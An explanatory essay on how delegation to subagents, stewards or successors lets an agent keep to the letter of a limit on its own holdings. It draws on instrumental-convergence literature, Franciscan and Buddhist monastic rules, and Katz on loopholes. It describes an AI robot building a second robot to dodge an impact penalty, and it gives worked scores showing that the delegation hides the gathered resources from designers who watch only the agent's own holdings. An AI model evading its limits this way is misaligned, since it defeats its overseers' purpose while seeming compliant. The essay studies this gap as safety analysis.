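# Delegation and subagents as loopholes in goals that restrict one's own holdings

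## Goals that limit what their holder may own or control

A self-limiting goal is a goal whose content restricts its holder's own holdings, power or conduct. Holdings are anything an agent owns or controls that can serve its plans, such as money, goods, land, computing power and influence. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to bring something about, so a person, a religious order or a computer program can be one. Buddhist monks and Franciscan friars took on such goals long ago, and AI safety researchers have tried to write similar ones into machines. An agent can sometimes keep to the letter of such a goal while another party holds what the goal forbids the agent to hold.

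A thirteenth-century Franciscan friar who had sworn to own nothing could still sleep in a house and read the books in it. Under a declaration of 1245, the house and the books belonged to the pope's Church, not to him or his order. Capdox's *Ordinem vestrum of Innocent IV (1245)* gives the declaration in English.

Another example comes from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a post about whether designers can restrain an AI agent by penalising the changes it makes. A robot moves around a simulated grid. Its designers reward it for reaching a blue button and penalise it when it comes within easier reach of a red button, which represents power that the robot should not gain. The robot builds a second robot from loose parts beside it, and the second robot takes a short route to the blue button. The first robot would have been penalised for taking that route itself.

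A loophole is an arrangement that satisfies the wording of a limit but defeats its author's purpose. The robot's arrangement is fairly clearly a loophole. People have long disputed whether the friar's is one too, and the friars made serious arguments in their own defence.

### Instrumental convergence

Limits on an AI agent's power are meant to address the worry about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals, including gathering resources. An agent has a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else.

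The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro was the first to explore the idea, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that systems pursuing goals of any sort will tend to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and come to act roughly as economists say a rational agent acts. From this he derives tendencies to guard those goals against tampering, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, says more bluntly that a system will have a motive to take resources others already have, and lists methods ranging from trade to murder.

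Many later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording of the claim. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a value convergent if attaining it would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue it. Bostrom's candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to acquire land and metal, because both can be turned into computers that calculate more decimals.

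Even a modest goal may not escape this reasoning. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which always picks the action with the best probability-weighted result. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less assurance than the one before, but even a tiny gain gives the agent reason to continue if checking sacrifices nothing it cares about and no better action is available. Bostrom makes a similar point about a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space, which could still use the matter outside that region for defences and for computers to plan how best to run the inside.

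The philosopher Christian Tarsney has made part of the claim precise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and L(*t*) is the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from position *t* in the tree. On the simplest of his definitions, position *a* gives more power than position *b* if L(*a*) contains every lottery in L(*b*) and at least one more.

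Suppose we know nothing about what the agent values. Tarsney models this ignorance by drawing its values at random, without favouring any outcome over another. Such an agent is more likely to choose *a* than *b*, because it can do from *a* whatever it could do from *b*, so *a* is never worse and for some values is better. If *a* extends the agent's options in every direction (formally, if L(*b*) lies in the interior of L(*a*)), the agent chooses *a* with probability 1. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to this case, but only with some idealisation.

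The results are limited because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can always predict which of two positions an agent with unknown values is more likely to choose. He thinks the results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

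Other philosophers doubt that the thesis supports the conclusions that some writers on AI risk have drawn from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's wording combines, that resources would help an agent with its goals and that the agent will pursue those resources. He remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that the leading arguments don't establish a third, still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to test the thesis. Tarsney reads him as accepting some convergent goals but not counting power-seeking among them.

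The puzzle about self-limiting goals depends only on the weakest of these claims. If resources help with nearly any goal, then nearly any agent has some reason to gather them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

### Why "own nothing" looks like an exception

The goal of making 32 paperclips limits the end but not the means, whereas a goal such as "own nothing" restricts the means themselves. A friar who has vowed to own nothing would break his vow by holding a field in his own name, however useful the crops. Bostrom's test is whether attaining a thing would make the agent's goal more likely to be achieved, and property fails it here because owning any would defeat the goal.

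The literature on convergence allows for such goals but discusses them only briefly. Omohundro expects the drive to acquire resources to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and a goal that forbids acquisition would seem to counteract it. Bostrom mentions the renunciation of material acquisitiveness among the values that designers might, with deliberate effort, build into a superintelligence. He also allows that a superintelligence might have a final value that requires it to abstain from developing certain technologies. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes among its "pathological cases" an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and concludes that such a goal will limit the AI's growth and power.

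Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, and might hold back even where seeking power would otherwise best serve its goals. He concedes that if this aversion can be arbitrarily strong, we can't be certain that every agent will pursue any given instrumental goal. But he doubts that this undermines the weaker claims about what agents are *likely* to do. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than a desire for it, and the two possibilities roughly cancel out.

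That reply is about forecasting the behaviour of agents whose goals nobody knows. It doesn't apply to an agent we know has the aversion, such as a man who took a vow or a program into which engineers wrote a penalty. Such an agent also rarely has the aversion as its only goal. Someone who wanted only to own nothing could give everything away and do nothing more. But the friar also wants to preach, for which he needs a roof and some books, and the robot has to reach its blue button. These other goals give them the usual reason to acquire resources, and the limit has to hold despite it.

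### Title, control, use and benefit

How well the limit holds depends a good deal on what it means to "have" something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes property in general as the rules that govern access to, and control of, material resources and other things of value. Private property is the arrangement that allots particular objects to particular people, to use and manage as they please and to the exclusion of everyone else, including people who need the objects more. In that familiar case one person stands in every relation to the thing at once, and the single word "have" does well enough. But it covers at least four relations:

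- **Legal title.** The law treats the thing as yours, and you can go to court to claim it.
- **Control.** You decide what happens to it, for instance who may touch it and where it goes.
- **Use.** You are the one who lives in it, drives it or reads it.
- **Benefit.** The thing serves your needs or your plans, whoever happens to be handling it.

A leased car can have one party who owns it, another who controls it, another who uses it and another who benefits from it. Motability is a British scheme through which disabled people lease vehicles, and a parent can take part on behalf of a disabled child. Suppose a mother arranges such a lease and names a carer as one of the drivers (the scheme includes up to three). The lessor keeps the title, the mother has most of the control, the carer uses the car, and the child benefits when the carer drives to the shops for her. According to Which?'s *Motability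 car scheme explained*, the person who leases the car doesn't have to be in it, provided the journey is for that person's benefit, so the carer can make the trip without the child.

The Motability scheme requires that the disabled customer benefit from the car, and benefit is the hardest of the four relations to observe. A register can show who holds title to a car, but not for whose benefit someone drove it. When none of the drivers lives at the customer's address, Motability may consider fitting a location tracker to make sure the customer benefits directly.

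Limiting one of these relations does not limit the other three. The friar has renounced title to the house but still uses it and benefits from it. Someone else might renounce handling money but still benefit from money that a friend keeps and spends for him. The robot's simulated floor has no law and therefore no title, so the relations that matter there are control (what the robot could bring about if it tried) and benefit (whether its score goes up).

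Control is less tangible than the car example suggests, because it can depend on other people's willingness to go along. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them named other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any pizza on the menu, and so has absolute power over the order in Tarsney's sense, even though none of them owns the pizzeria or outranks the others. A friend who had renounced all property would have as much power over the order as the rest.

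### Rewards, penalties and dependents

Designers often give an AI agent its goal in the form of numbers. A reward is a number that a rule attaches to some event, such as a robot's arrival at a button, and the agent's program picks the actions that it expects to bring the highest total. The machine can't spend the reward, and nothing in the definition says that it enjoys it. A penalty is a number that the rule takes away. The designers of the robot in the opening example combine the two like this:

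total = reward − weight × penalty

The designers choose the weight, a positive number that determines how much the penalty matters. A delivery robot might earn 10 points for a parcel and incur one unit of penalty for each door it unlocks. The short route has two locked doors. The long route has none, but the parcel arrives late and earns only 6 points. With a weight of 3, the short route scores 10 − 6 = 4 points, so the robot takes the long route. With a weight of 1, the short route scores 10 − 2 = 8 points, so the robot unlocks the doors. The agent will therefore accept a penalty when the reward is large enough, whereas a friar's vow forbids a private income no matter how many sermons he preaches.

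Both kinds of limit still allow other parties to hold things or act for the limited agent. A *dependent* is any other party whose holdings or acts serve that agent. A dependent need not be weaker or lower in rank than the agent, so the pope is a dependent of the friar whose house he owns. Other dependents include patrons, stewards who keep funds for a monk and buy what he needs, and trustees who hold property for someone else's benefit.

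AI agents can also build dependents for themselves. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent builds or directs and that acts alongside it, as the second robot does while the first one waits. A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds to carry on in its place, as when a program writes an improved version of itself, starts it running and then shuts down. People do something similar when they hand an office to a chosen heir, but software can do it far more easily. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or copy themselves exactly, so the survival of one particular body or running program may matter little to them as long as their goals carry on. With a limit worded "I must not", it is then also unclear which program "I" refers to.

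An agent might be limited in what it may own or control, but still have another goal that resources would serve and access to a dependent that has no such limit. Does the limit remove the agent's motive to gather resources, or does it only move those resources to the dependent?

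## When such a goal gives a reason to work through others

A limit on an agent's holdings can leave its motive for gathering resources intact and merely move those resources to a dependent. This happens when four conditions hold together:

1. The limit is *indexical*, meaning that it names its bearer. "I must not own this house" is indexical, and "nobody may own this house" is not.
2. The agent has a further aim that needs holdings.
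3. A dependent can have those holdings and will serve the aim well enough.
4. The limit does not count the act of appointing or building the dependent.

The arrangement works only if all of these conditions hold. If the friar had vowed that his house should have no owner, the pope's owning it would have broken the vow. If the pope were likely to sell the house next year, his owning it would be of little use to the friar. And if the friar had vowed neither to own a house nor to let anyone own one for him, accepting the offer would have broken his vow.

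The need for a further aim connects the loophole to the wider debate about instrumental convergence. Thorstad reads Gallow's work as showing that nobody can derive a troubling kind of power-seeking without substantive assumptions about an agent's nature and motives. The loophole also depends on such an assumption, but a modest one that is often easy to check. For example, the friar preaches in public, and the robot's designers know which button they reward.

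### A worked example

Suppose an agent's aim is worth *G* = 10 points, and achieving it takes holdings of *h* = 100 units. The designers subtract *p* = 0.2 points for every unit the agent holds. If the agent acquires the holdings itself, it is sure to achieve the aim, and it scores

*G* − *ph* = 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.

Doing nothing scores 0, so an agent without a dependent leaves the resources alone, as the designers intended. If a dependent can hold the 100 units and has a probability *r* = 0.7 of achieving the aim, delegation scores *rG* = 7 on average, because the penalty covers only what the agent itself holds.

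The agent prefers the dependent to holding the means itself whenever *rG* > *G* − *ph*, which rearranges to

*ph* > (1 − *r*)*G*.

The left side is the penalty the agent avoids, and the right side is what it loses on average through the dependent's failures. Here the agent avoids 20 points of penalty and loses an average of 3.

A much weaker penalty would have the same effect, because holding the units and delegating them score the same at *p* = 0.03. At *p* = 0.05, an agent with no dependent would hold the units itself and score 5, so the penalty is too weak to stop it. With a dependent available, the agent would hand everything over and score 7. Designers who watched only the agent's own holdings would see them fall from 100 units to none and might conclude that the penalty was working. A higher penalty wouldn't help, because *p* doesn't appear in the score for delegation.

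The dependent doesn't have to be very good, either. At the original penalty, one who succeeds one time in twenty still brings in half a point on average, which is better than doing nothing. Real dependents usually require at least wages and supervision, however. If these lower the agent's score by *c*, the agent delegates only when *rG* > *c*, so a loss of 1 point would rule out any dependent who succeeds less than a tenth of the time.

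Because no reward can outweigh a vow, *p* in effect grows without bound. The inequality then holds for any dependent with any chance of success. A strict vow therefore gives its holder more reason to look for a steward than a mild penalty would.

Designers can respond by *attribution*, a rule that counts one party's holdings as another's for the purpose of a limit, as tax law often does. Suppose they count a share *a* of the dependent's holdings against the agent, whether or not the dependent succeeds. Delegation now scores

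*rG* − *aph* = 7 − 20*a*,

which beats doing nothing only while *a* is below 0.35.

| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Holds the 100 units itself | −10 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Uses a dependent whose holdings do not count | 7 |
| Uses a dependent, with 35% of its holdings counted | 0 |
| Uses a dependent, with all of its holdings counted | −13 |

The figure of 0.35 depends on *G* and *r*, which the designers may not know. If the aim were worth 18 points, the agent would still lose 2 points by holding the units itself, but the threshold for *a* would rise to 0.63. Counting everything (*a* = 1) is safer. Delegation then scores *rG* − *ph*, which is never more than *G* − *ph*, so the agent gains nothing by delegating what it would not do itself. This assumes that the dependent needs as many units as the agent would, and that the designers know who the dependents are, since *a* is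 0 for any dependent they overlook.

### Requirements that mention their bearer

Moral philosophers draw a distinction close to the one between indexical and non-indexical limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew it in 1970, and Derek Parfit later supplied the names *agent-relative* and *agent-neutral*. Nagel's test is to write out the general principle behind a reason and see whether the person who has the reason appears in it. "If an act will make someone happy, there is reason to do it" is agent-neutral. "If an act will make your friend happy, you have reason to do it" is agent-relative, because it matters whose friend it is. Parfit calls a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims.

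The friar's vow is agent-relative on either version. It gives each friar the aim that *he* own nothing, so the pope's ownership of the house doesn't conflict with any friar's aim. An agent-neutral vow would aim for nobody to own the house, and the pope's ownership would then be as bad as a friar's.

To close the loophole, designers have to apply the limit to a state of the world, whoever brings it about, such as the total amount that anyone holds. Taking the "I" out of the limit isn't quite enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle on which the fact that an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This principle is agent-neutral because it doesn't mention its bearer, but it gives me no reason to reduce the number of assaults that other people commit. Similarly, a friar could accept the principle that acquiring property is wrong, which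 has no "I" in it, and still have no reason under that principle to stop the pope from acquiring some.

A goal of keeping everyone's holdings low is dangerous because it gives the agent a reason to take or destroy what other people have. Tarsney doesn't settle whether agents that seek power for themselves will also seek to disempower others, and he suggests formal work to find out when they would. An agent with this goal would seek to disempower others, because doing so would be part of its final goal.

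Designers might do better to keep the limit indexical but apply it to power in Tarsney's sense, meaning everything the agent could bring about if it tried. An obliging dependent adds to that power, as the meek friends did in the pizza example, so the limit would cover a steward who follows instructions. It would do less to restrict a dependent that pursues the agent's aim unasked and ignores the agent's orders, because the agent can't direct what that dependent holds.

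### Katz on why loopholes persist

Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that moral rules of this kind will always leave ways around them. In one of his examples, two actresses, Mildred and Abigail, compete for the same parts, and Mildred knows that Abigail has been unfaithful to her husband. Threatening to tell him unless Abigail stayed away from an audition would be blackmail. Mildred instead posts the husband a letter, timed to arrive during the audition, and lets Abigail know. Abigail stays at home to intercept it, and Mildred gets the part. Alexander reports in *Ill-Gotten Gains*, a review of Katz's 1996 book of the same name, that Katz thinks Mildred has obtained the benefits of blackmail without its guilt, in morals as well as in law.

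Katz generalises from such cases. A consequentialist morality would judge Mildred's two plans by their results. Any other morality forbids some ways of reaching a result and permits others, so a person who wants the result can search for a permitted way. Katz calls this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. His argument applies to agent-relative rules in particular, because most philosophers regard rules as agent-relative if they forbid an act even when it would prevent more acts of the same sort, as "do not steal" does. Delegation is perhaps the plainest instance, since "I must not hold it" permits plans in which someone else holds the thing.

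Alexander believes Katz is wrong. On the conventional view, loopholes exist because legislators can't make the wording of a rule match its purpose exactly, and lawyers exploit the difference. Morality has no legislators and no official wording, so Mildred is morally a blackmailer whatever the statute says. One can agree with Alexander about Mildred and still accept that a rule against certain means leaves other means open.

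Katz calls the conventional view the mismatch theory and attacks it in a blog post, *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*. One of his counterexamples is delegation under a rule about one's own conduct. Religious law forbids Jews to turn on a light on the Sabbath, and some have hired a gentile to do it for them. If the mismatch theory were true, Katz argues, these believers would be taking advantage of God's failure to draft his commandments tightly, and they clearly don't see themselves as doing that. (The example is simplified. Rabbinic law restricts such requests, which is a way of counting the act of appointing a dependent.)

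How believers see themselves may not settle the matter. But these arrangements may also make sense because a rule's purpose can be as indexical as its wording. Having a gentile work on the Sabbath isn't a loophole if the commandment exists so that a Jew will rest, but it completely defeats the commandment's purpose if the aim is a quiet, dark house. Similarly, the pope's title is harmless if a friar's vow was meant to keep him from claiming things as his own, but much less so if it was meant to make him live as the poor do.

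In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, Katz draws his own explanation of loopholes from voting theory. A majority of legislators may prefer a bill to the status quo, an amended bill to the original, and the status quo to the amended bill. An opponent can then kill the bill by getting a vote on the amendment first, even though a majority supported the bill and nobody exploited a gap between the letter and the spirit of the voting rules. Katz thinks that a law combining several criteria resembles an assembly combining several voters, and that lawyers can manipulate it in the same way.

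Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, formalize the comparison. They represent a legal system as a function that takes any set of available options and returns the legal ones. A person can manipulate the system by *contraction*, removing one option so that another becomes legal, or by *expansion*, adding an option to get the same effect. Contraction is possible in self-defense law, for example, because someone under deadly attack may not kill the attacker if able to escape, but may if there is no way out. Restating a result of the economist Amartya Sen, they prove that a legal system is immune to both kinds of manipulation only if it ranks all possible options in a single list and permits whichever available ones rank highest. They argue that no reasonable legal system does this, because the law has to accommodate different people's interests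 and combine different doctrines. They also argue that rules against evasion can have only limited success, even with perfect enforcement.

In one of their examples of everyday circumvention, a taxpayer gives an income-producing asset to someone in a lower tax bracket, and the new owner pays tax on the income at the lower rate.

But their theorem doesn't explain why the agent in the worked example delegates. That agent ranks all its options by a single score, so it meets the condition for immunity to contraction and expansion. It delegates because the score leaves out what the dependent holds. The mismatch theory seems right for a machine that maximises a score, and designers can reduce the problem by changing what the score counts. A vow or body of law that weighs several considerations may also be open to Katz's kind of manipulation, and better drafting would not remove all of it.

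### An agent whose only goal is to own nothing

If an agent's only aim is to hold nothing, *G* is 0 and a dependent has nothing to achieve for it, so delegation and inaction both score 0. Such a goal seems to give the agent no use for resources.

But an agent can receive things without seeking them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will leave this agent 100 units in a will. At the earlier penalty of 0.2 points per unit, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points. The agent could build a guard that turns away nine bequests out of ten, which would reduce the expected penalty to 0.02 points, a gain of 0.18. A second guard of the same quality would add another 0.018. If the guards' holdings don't count, the agent has a reason to build both, and a third, however many units of fencing each one holds.

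Like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, this agent stops taking precautions only when a further one has a downside for it. Full attribution would create such a downside by counting the guards' holdings as the agent's own. A first guard that held more than 0.9 units would then do the agent more harm than good.

The agent might accept some holdings to avoid others. Suppose it has to hold half a unit itself to pay for the first guard. It loses 0.1 points by doing so but avoids losing 0.18, so an agent whose only goal is to hold as little as possible would take the half unit. Ceasing to exist may be a simpler solution, because an agent that no longer exists can't inherit anything. This reverses Bostrom's argument that an agent has a motive to survive because it can help to bring about its goal if it is still around.

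A preference for certainty may not be limited to odd goals like this one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers agents whose desires are chosen at random and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards choices that leave less to chance. The same bias would count against an unreliable dependent, so it favours building guards more clearly than hiring stewards.

Whether a guard serves the goal depends on what it means to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of promotion. He considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence. The case for guards depends on something like the probability-based account, on which an act promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved.

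A good reply to the worry about guards is that a person can treat "own nothing" as a rule to obey rather than a quantity to minimise. A friar obeys the rule by declining whatever people offer him. If he would decline a bequest, the chance that somebody will leave him one doesn't threaten his obedience, and a guard could not make him more obedient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much this reply depends on the form of the rule. If my reason not to steal is that I should minimise my own stealing, I have no reason to steal to prevent five thefts by other people. But I do have a reason to steal once today if only that will keep me from stealing more next year. To avoid this, the reason has to be relative to the present moment as well as to me, so that I must not steal *now*. The entry reports a doubt about whether a reason of that form still sets a goal to promote, since the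 only way to promote an act right now is to perform it. This helps the renouncer, because a guard has no work to do if the only thing to promote is the renouncer's declining what is in front of him.

Katz (1999), in *Preempting Oneself*, discusses the same structure using a story about Arthur MacArthur, an American army captain in New Orleans. A cotton broker offered him a large bribe for the use of army transport. MacArthur sent the money to the Treasury and asked for a transfer, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." Katz then imagines that his superiors refuse and that MacArthur commits a minor offence to get posted elsewhere. Katz thinks he probably shouldn't, even though his record at the end of his life would look better for it. Katz holds that people who accept such rules may not weigh one wrong against another when deciding what to do, although they can't avoid adding wrongs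 up when judging a whole life. The renouncer who takes half a unit to pay for a guard is in MacArthur's position, and the rule forbids him to take the half unit.

A numerical penalty like the one in the worked example doesn't have this form. The agent adds up the penalty for everything it expects to hold and looks for plans that make the total smaller. To get the friar's kind of restraint, designers would have to build an agent that discards forbidden acts before comparing the rest, and that doesn't treat its own future breaches as something to reduce. Telling the agent to accept a good enough score may not achieve this, since it could still build a successor that maximises. And although the friar's rule gives him no reason to hire a guard, it also gives him no reason to refuse a steward unless it forbids him to appoint one.

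## Buddhist monks and the stewards who hold their funds

A monk of the Theravada school, the main form of Buddhism in Thailand and Sri Lanka, may not accept money, but a lay person may keep money for the monk's needs and use it to buy him a robe. The monks' code of discipline contains both the ban and this arrangement, and it lists the sentences a monk may use when he wants the robe.

### The rule on money

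Thirty of the code's rules are *nissaggiya pacittiya*, meaning a monk who breaks one must give up what he wrongly obtained and then confess. Nissaggiya Pacittiya 18, the money rule, forbids a monk from taking gold, silver or money, having someone else take it, or consenting to someone leaving it for him. Money here means whatever people use in commerce, which in ancient India included coins of copper, wood and resin.

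The canonical text (*Rūpiyasikkhāpada*, in Pali and English on dhamma.gift) traces the rule to a monk named Upananda. A family regularly put food aside for him. One morning their son cried for meat, and they gave him the monk's portion. The father offered to spend a coin on something else for Upananda, who asked for the coin instead. The father handed it over, then complained that the Buddha's monks accepted money as ordinary people did. He objected to the form of the gift rather than its value, since he had been willing to spend the same coin on food for Upananda.

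The words "have someone else take it" in the money rule prevent a monk from simply telling another person to accept money for him. Part of the act of appointing an agent therefore breaks the rule. *The Silk Chapter*, part of a modern commentary on the code by the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu, gives examples. A monk breaks the rule if he tells a donor to give money to a steward, or if he tells the steward to take it, put it in a donation box or even "do what he thinks appropriate".

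A monk can break the ban on consenting by saying nothing while a donor puts money down beside him. He avoids the offence if he refuses in thought, word or deed, so thinking "This is not proper for me" is enough, though nobody else can check whether he thought it.

A monk who has accepted money must give it up before a formal meeting of the community, and he never gets it back. If a lay follower then uses it to buy ghee, oil, honey or syrup, every monk except the offender may have some. The rule concerns accepting money, but the penalty also keeps the offender from benefiting from it. If no lay person will buy anything with the money or get rid of it, the monks appoint a monk to throw it away without noticing where it lands. An ancient commentary recommends that he close his eyes and aim for a river, a cliff or a jungle thicket.

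### A robe fund, step by step

Upananda also prompted Nissaggiya Pacittiya 10, the robe-fund rule. In *Monks' Relinquishment 10*, a translation of the canonical text, a government minister sends a messenger with money to buy Upananda a robe. Upananda refuses the money and points out a lay follower who happens to be visiting the monastery. The messenger instructs this man, who becomes Upananda's steward.

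Upananda does nothing more until the minister has sent word three times that he wants Upananda to use the robe. He then calls on the steward on the day of a town meeting, when latecomers are fined fifty coins. The steward asks him to wait a day, but Upananda grabs him by the belt and gets the robe. The steward is late for the meeting, and the townspeople grumble that it isn't easy even to do these monks a service.

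The Buddha rebukes Upananda for refusing to wait, and lays down a procedure:

1. A messenger brings a robe fund (gold, a pearl or a gem) and asks the monk to accept it.
2. The monk gives a set refusal. Monks do not receive robe funds, he says, but they do receive allowable robes at the right time.
3. The messenger may ask whether anyone provides services for him. If the monk needs a robe, he points out a monastery attendant or a lay follower and says, "He provides services for the monks."
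4. The messenger instructs the steward and tells the monk that he has done so.
5. The monk goes to the steward and says, "I need a robe." He may remind him two or three times.
6. If no robe appears, the monk may go and stand near the steward in silence, at most six times. If the steward asks why he has come, he answers, "You know."
7. If there is still no robe, the monk goes to the donor, or sends word, that he has had no benefit from the fund and that the donor should recover it.

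A monk who presses the steward beyond these limits commits a minor offence. If he then gets the robe, he must forfeit it and confess, even if he had lost count. His fellow monks then return the robe to him, so the penalty is much lighter than the one for taking money.

The monk can trade one spoken reminder for two silent visits. If he speaks *v* times and stands in silence *s* times, he stays within the rule as long as

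2*v* + *s* ≤ 12.

A monk who has given three spoken reminders may still make six silent visits, but after six reminders he may make none. He also loses a visit if he sits down, accepts a gift or teaches while he is there.

Upananda had refused the money and pointed out the lay follower, as the procedure requires, and the Buddha does not criticise him for having a steward. The limits on reminders protect the steward, who is doing the monk a favour. They also protect the arrangement because, as Thanissaro notes, a steward whom monks treat badly will not want to serve them again.

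### Who owns the fund

The robe-fund rule mentions only robes, but the Mendaka allowance, named after the donor who inspired it, covers whatever a monk may properly have. The Buddha observes there that some people give gold to stewards and tell them to provide a monk with what is allowable. He lets monks accept the allowable things that come from the gold but forbids them to accept or seek the gold itself.

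The money belongs to the donor until the steward spends it, much as the friar's house belonged to the pope. So if the steward fails him, the monk tells the donor to take back "what is yours". The steward has most of the control, since he decides when to buy and what price to pay, but it is the monk who benefits and who uses whatever is bought.

The monk has a little control too. He can say what he needs, and if he sees the steward getting a bad deal, he can say "Don't take it." *Nissaggiya Pācittiya*, another part of Thanissaro's commentary, allows a bank to be the steward, even if the account is in the monk's name. But the monk may not sign a cheque or present a withdrawal slip, because each is an order to pay.

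### Hints and orders

The code allows a monk to state facts but not to give orders, because giving an order amounts to treating the money as his own.

| Situation | The monk may say | The monk may not say |
|---|---|---|
| A donor asks whether he has a steward | "He provides services for the monks" | "Give it to him" |
| He needs a robe | "I need a robe" | "Buy me a robe" |
| A donor brings money for a new building | "The donation box is over there" | "Put it there" |
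| He wants to exchange something he has with a seller | "I have this. I have need of such-and-such" | "Give that for this" |

If a donor asks "To whom should I give this?", the monk may not point to anyone, since he would then be directing the money. Thanissaro advises the monk to bring up the subject of stewards, so that the donor will ask a question the monk can answer.

The donor's wording also matters. An offer of a herd of cows "for the purpose of milk products for the Sangha" (the community of monks) is acceptable, because monks may have milk. If the donor says he is giving the cows to the Sangha to provide the milk, the monks must refuse.

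The authorities disagree about how strict to be. The ancient commentary lets a monk tell his steward, in effect, to use one thing to get another and hand it over. Thanissaro rejects this because the canonical analysis of the robe-fund rule permits only statements of need. The commentary also lets a monk remind a steward any number of times if the donor chose the steward. Thanissaro finds nothing in the canon for or against this, but would still apply the usual limit out of consideration for the steward.

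Thanissaro admits that the rules can look like hair-splitting. If a steward always buys whatever the monk mentions, "I need a robe" has the same effect as "Buy me a robe," and the monk has a good deal of power over the fund, in Tarsney's sense of power. The wording matters more when the steward is busy or reluctant. He can ignore a hint without disobeying anyone, and after the last silent visit the monk has to leave him alone.

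### The case that stewards are part of the design

Whether using a steward is a loophole depends on what the money rules are for. Thanissaro gives freedom from worry as one purpose. A monk who accepts money also accepts the cares and dangers of owning it, and a monk who arranges a trade becomes responsible for its fairness to both sides. With a steward, the donor keeps the burdens of ownership and the steward becomes responsible for the trade, so in these respects the arrangement serves the rules' purpose.

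Vinaya Class' *Money and the Vinaya*, a set of teaching notes for monks, emphasises dependence on lay people. A monk without money can't buy what he needs, so he has to rely on others for it, though he isn't entitled to their help. If nobody has invited him to ask for things or left a fund for him, he makes do with what he has, unless he is in serious trouble, for instance if he is very ill or all his robes have been stolen.

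Stewards extend this system to donors who live too far away to hear what the monk needs. In one example, a supporter leaves money with a steward for a monk's dental care while the monk's teeth are still fine. When the monk later gets a toothache, he makes the appointment and the steward pays.

The money rule forbids a monk to have someone accept money for him, but the robe-fund rule lets a steward hold money for his benefit. Vinaya Class also addresses this apparent contradiction, explaining that the money in the fund is not the monk's. He may not have a steward keep money that he considers "mine", and he should be clear in his own mind about the difference between such money and the fund.

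The strongest evidence that the monastic code intentionally allows stewards is that it closes loopholes elsewhere. The Buddha allowed each monk three robes, but some monks then wore one set of three in the village, another in the monastery and a third on the way to bathe. He responded by forbidding monks to keep extra robe-cloth, and later allowed them to keep it for up to ten days.

Nissaggiya Pacittiya 19 forbids monks to obtain money through trade. Thanissaro explains that without it, the money rule and the rule against barter would have allowed a monk who chose his words carefully to have his steward speculate in currency. Rule 19 makes no exception for careful wording, so a monk may not even express a wish that the steward invest a fund for profit. The lawmakers anticipated this loophole and wrote out a procedure for stewards, so they probably kept the steward arrangement on purpose.

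A sceptic could point to another purpose of the money rule, which is to keep monks from the pleasures of the senses. In a discourse that monks often cite on this subject, the Buddha says that anyone who is allowed money is also allowed those pleasures, and that a person who is allowed them is no monk. A large fund and an obliging steward could provide many of them, and neither the money rule nor the robe-fund rule limits the size of a fund.

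Part of the answer is in the same discourse, where the Buddha lets monks look for thatch, timber, a cart or a workman when they need one. He evidently did not mean to deprive them of everything money can buy. The code also limits many goods directly. Besides the limit on robe-cloth, a monk must normally make a felt rug last six years, however much money his steward is holding. These limits do much to keep a monk's life simple, but they have weakened over time. For example, most monks now accept spare robes, which the ten-day limit originally ruled out.

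### Cheques, cards and vouchers

Modern forms of payment make "money" harder to define. Thanissaro counts something as money if people generally accept it in exchange, it has a standard value and anyone who holds it can spend it. Banknotes meet all three conditions, but personal cheques, credit and debit cards, gift cards and frequent flyer miles do not. A monk can therefore accept these other forms of payment without breaking the money rule.

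Thanissaro regards a cheque as a notice to a bank, which acts as a steward, and the funds as the donor's until someone cashes it. In his reading, a monk who cashes the cheque, or orders someone else to, breaks the money rule. If he buys something with a cheque or a card, he breaks the rule against barter. The safe course is to hand the cheque to his steward without saying what to do with it.

Monasteries differ on which forms of payment a monk may use. Vinaya Class lists cryptocurrencies, contactless cards and shopping vouchers among the things whose status monks should consider. Some communities permit a monk to use a voucher if the shop already has the donor's money, but not if using it would move money from one account to another. They rely on a precedent in the nuns' rules, under which a donor can leave money with a shopkeeper for a nun to draw on.

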